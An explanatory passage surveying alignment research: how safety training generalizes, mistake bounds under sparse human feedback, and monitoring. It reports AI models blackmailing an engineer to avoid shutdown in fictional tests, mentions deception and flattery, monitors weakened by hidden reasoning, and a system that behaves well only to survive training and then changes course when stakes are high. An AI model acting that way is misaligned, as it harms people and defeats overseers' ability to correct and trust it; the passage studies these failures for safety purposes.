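Safety training also has to work in situations that its examples do not cover. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models used almost entirely ordinary conversations. When researchers then tested the models as agents with access to tools in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour mainly to gaps in the safety training.

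They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model did not misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover other situations. It also made the tests less useful as a warning, because they now mostly measured performance on the training distribution.

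Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, had the same effect on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model has no tools and no stake in the outcome in these conversations. The resulting model also did best on the audits. The researchers had Claude rewrite every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step the rate was 19%, so using data unlike the test was not enough by itself.

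Other broad material helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to safety exercises gave a small further gain, even though the model never needed the tools.

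OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar method. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not extend to more realistic tests of conversations and agents. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is unclear which difference matters.

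Narrower fixes sometimes generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to look for.

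Training a model's general character seems to be harder. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes that Kutasov and colleagues describe are therefore better evidence about which training material to try than about how a model will behave in untested situations.

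### Learning from errors in use

Paul Christiano (2016) argues in *Handling adversarial errors* that no training set can cover everything, so a developer can never declare that a system has finished learning and will make no more mistakes. But a developer can sometimes guarantee a limit on the total number of mistakes, provided that the system keeps receiving feedback and learning from it.

The halving algorithm is a standard textbook example. Suppose the true rule is one of a million candidates. For each input, the learner gives the answer that most of the candidates with no errors so far would give, and then finds out the correct label. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever the inputs and their order. An adversary who finds an input that the learner misclassifies can exploit it only once, because the learner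 then eliminates every candidate that gets that input wrong.

The limit on mistakes depends on having finitely many candidates or some similar restriction. If the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1, an adversary can keep choosing inputs from the range where the threshold could still lie and force an unlimited number of mistakes.

The number of bad decisions also depends on how often the learner gets feedback. If people check a random 1% of decisions, a system makes about 100 bad decisions on average for each one it learns from, so a limit of 19 mistakes allows about 1,900 bad decisions. A system that stops learning once deployed has no such limit and can repeat the same error forever.

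Random checks can take a long time to find a single error that makes the final answer wrong. In Christiano's example, a system must determine whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. A checker repeatedly splits the range in half, follows one half at random, and finally tests the system's answer for a single number. If the system wrongly counts 1 as prime, its final answer is wrong, but the checker reaches 1 only once in 8,000 attempts on average. Feedback is more valuable on the inputs most likely to be surprising, much as the query learner for linear rules chooses which inputs to have labelled.

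People who check a model's decisions also have to recognize the bad ones. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models did, which makes its text less informative to a monitor. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity.

A limit on the number of mistakes does not limit the harm each one does. Suppose each mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm. If a system gets full feedback and makes 19 mistakes, the chance of such harm is about 17%. If it gets feedback on only 1% of decisions and makes 1,900 mistakes, such harm is almost certain. Mistakes can also happen when they would do serious harm. Christiano describes a possibility that he calls outlandish, in which a system does well in training only because that is how it survives selection, and changes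 its behaviour when the stakes are high. Continued training would penalize the change, but only after it had happened. Where a single mistake can be irreversible, the developer has to prevent the first one, for example by making the system abstain or wait for a person's approval before it acts.
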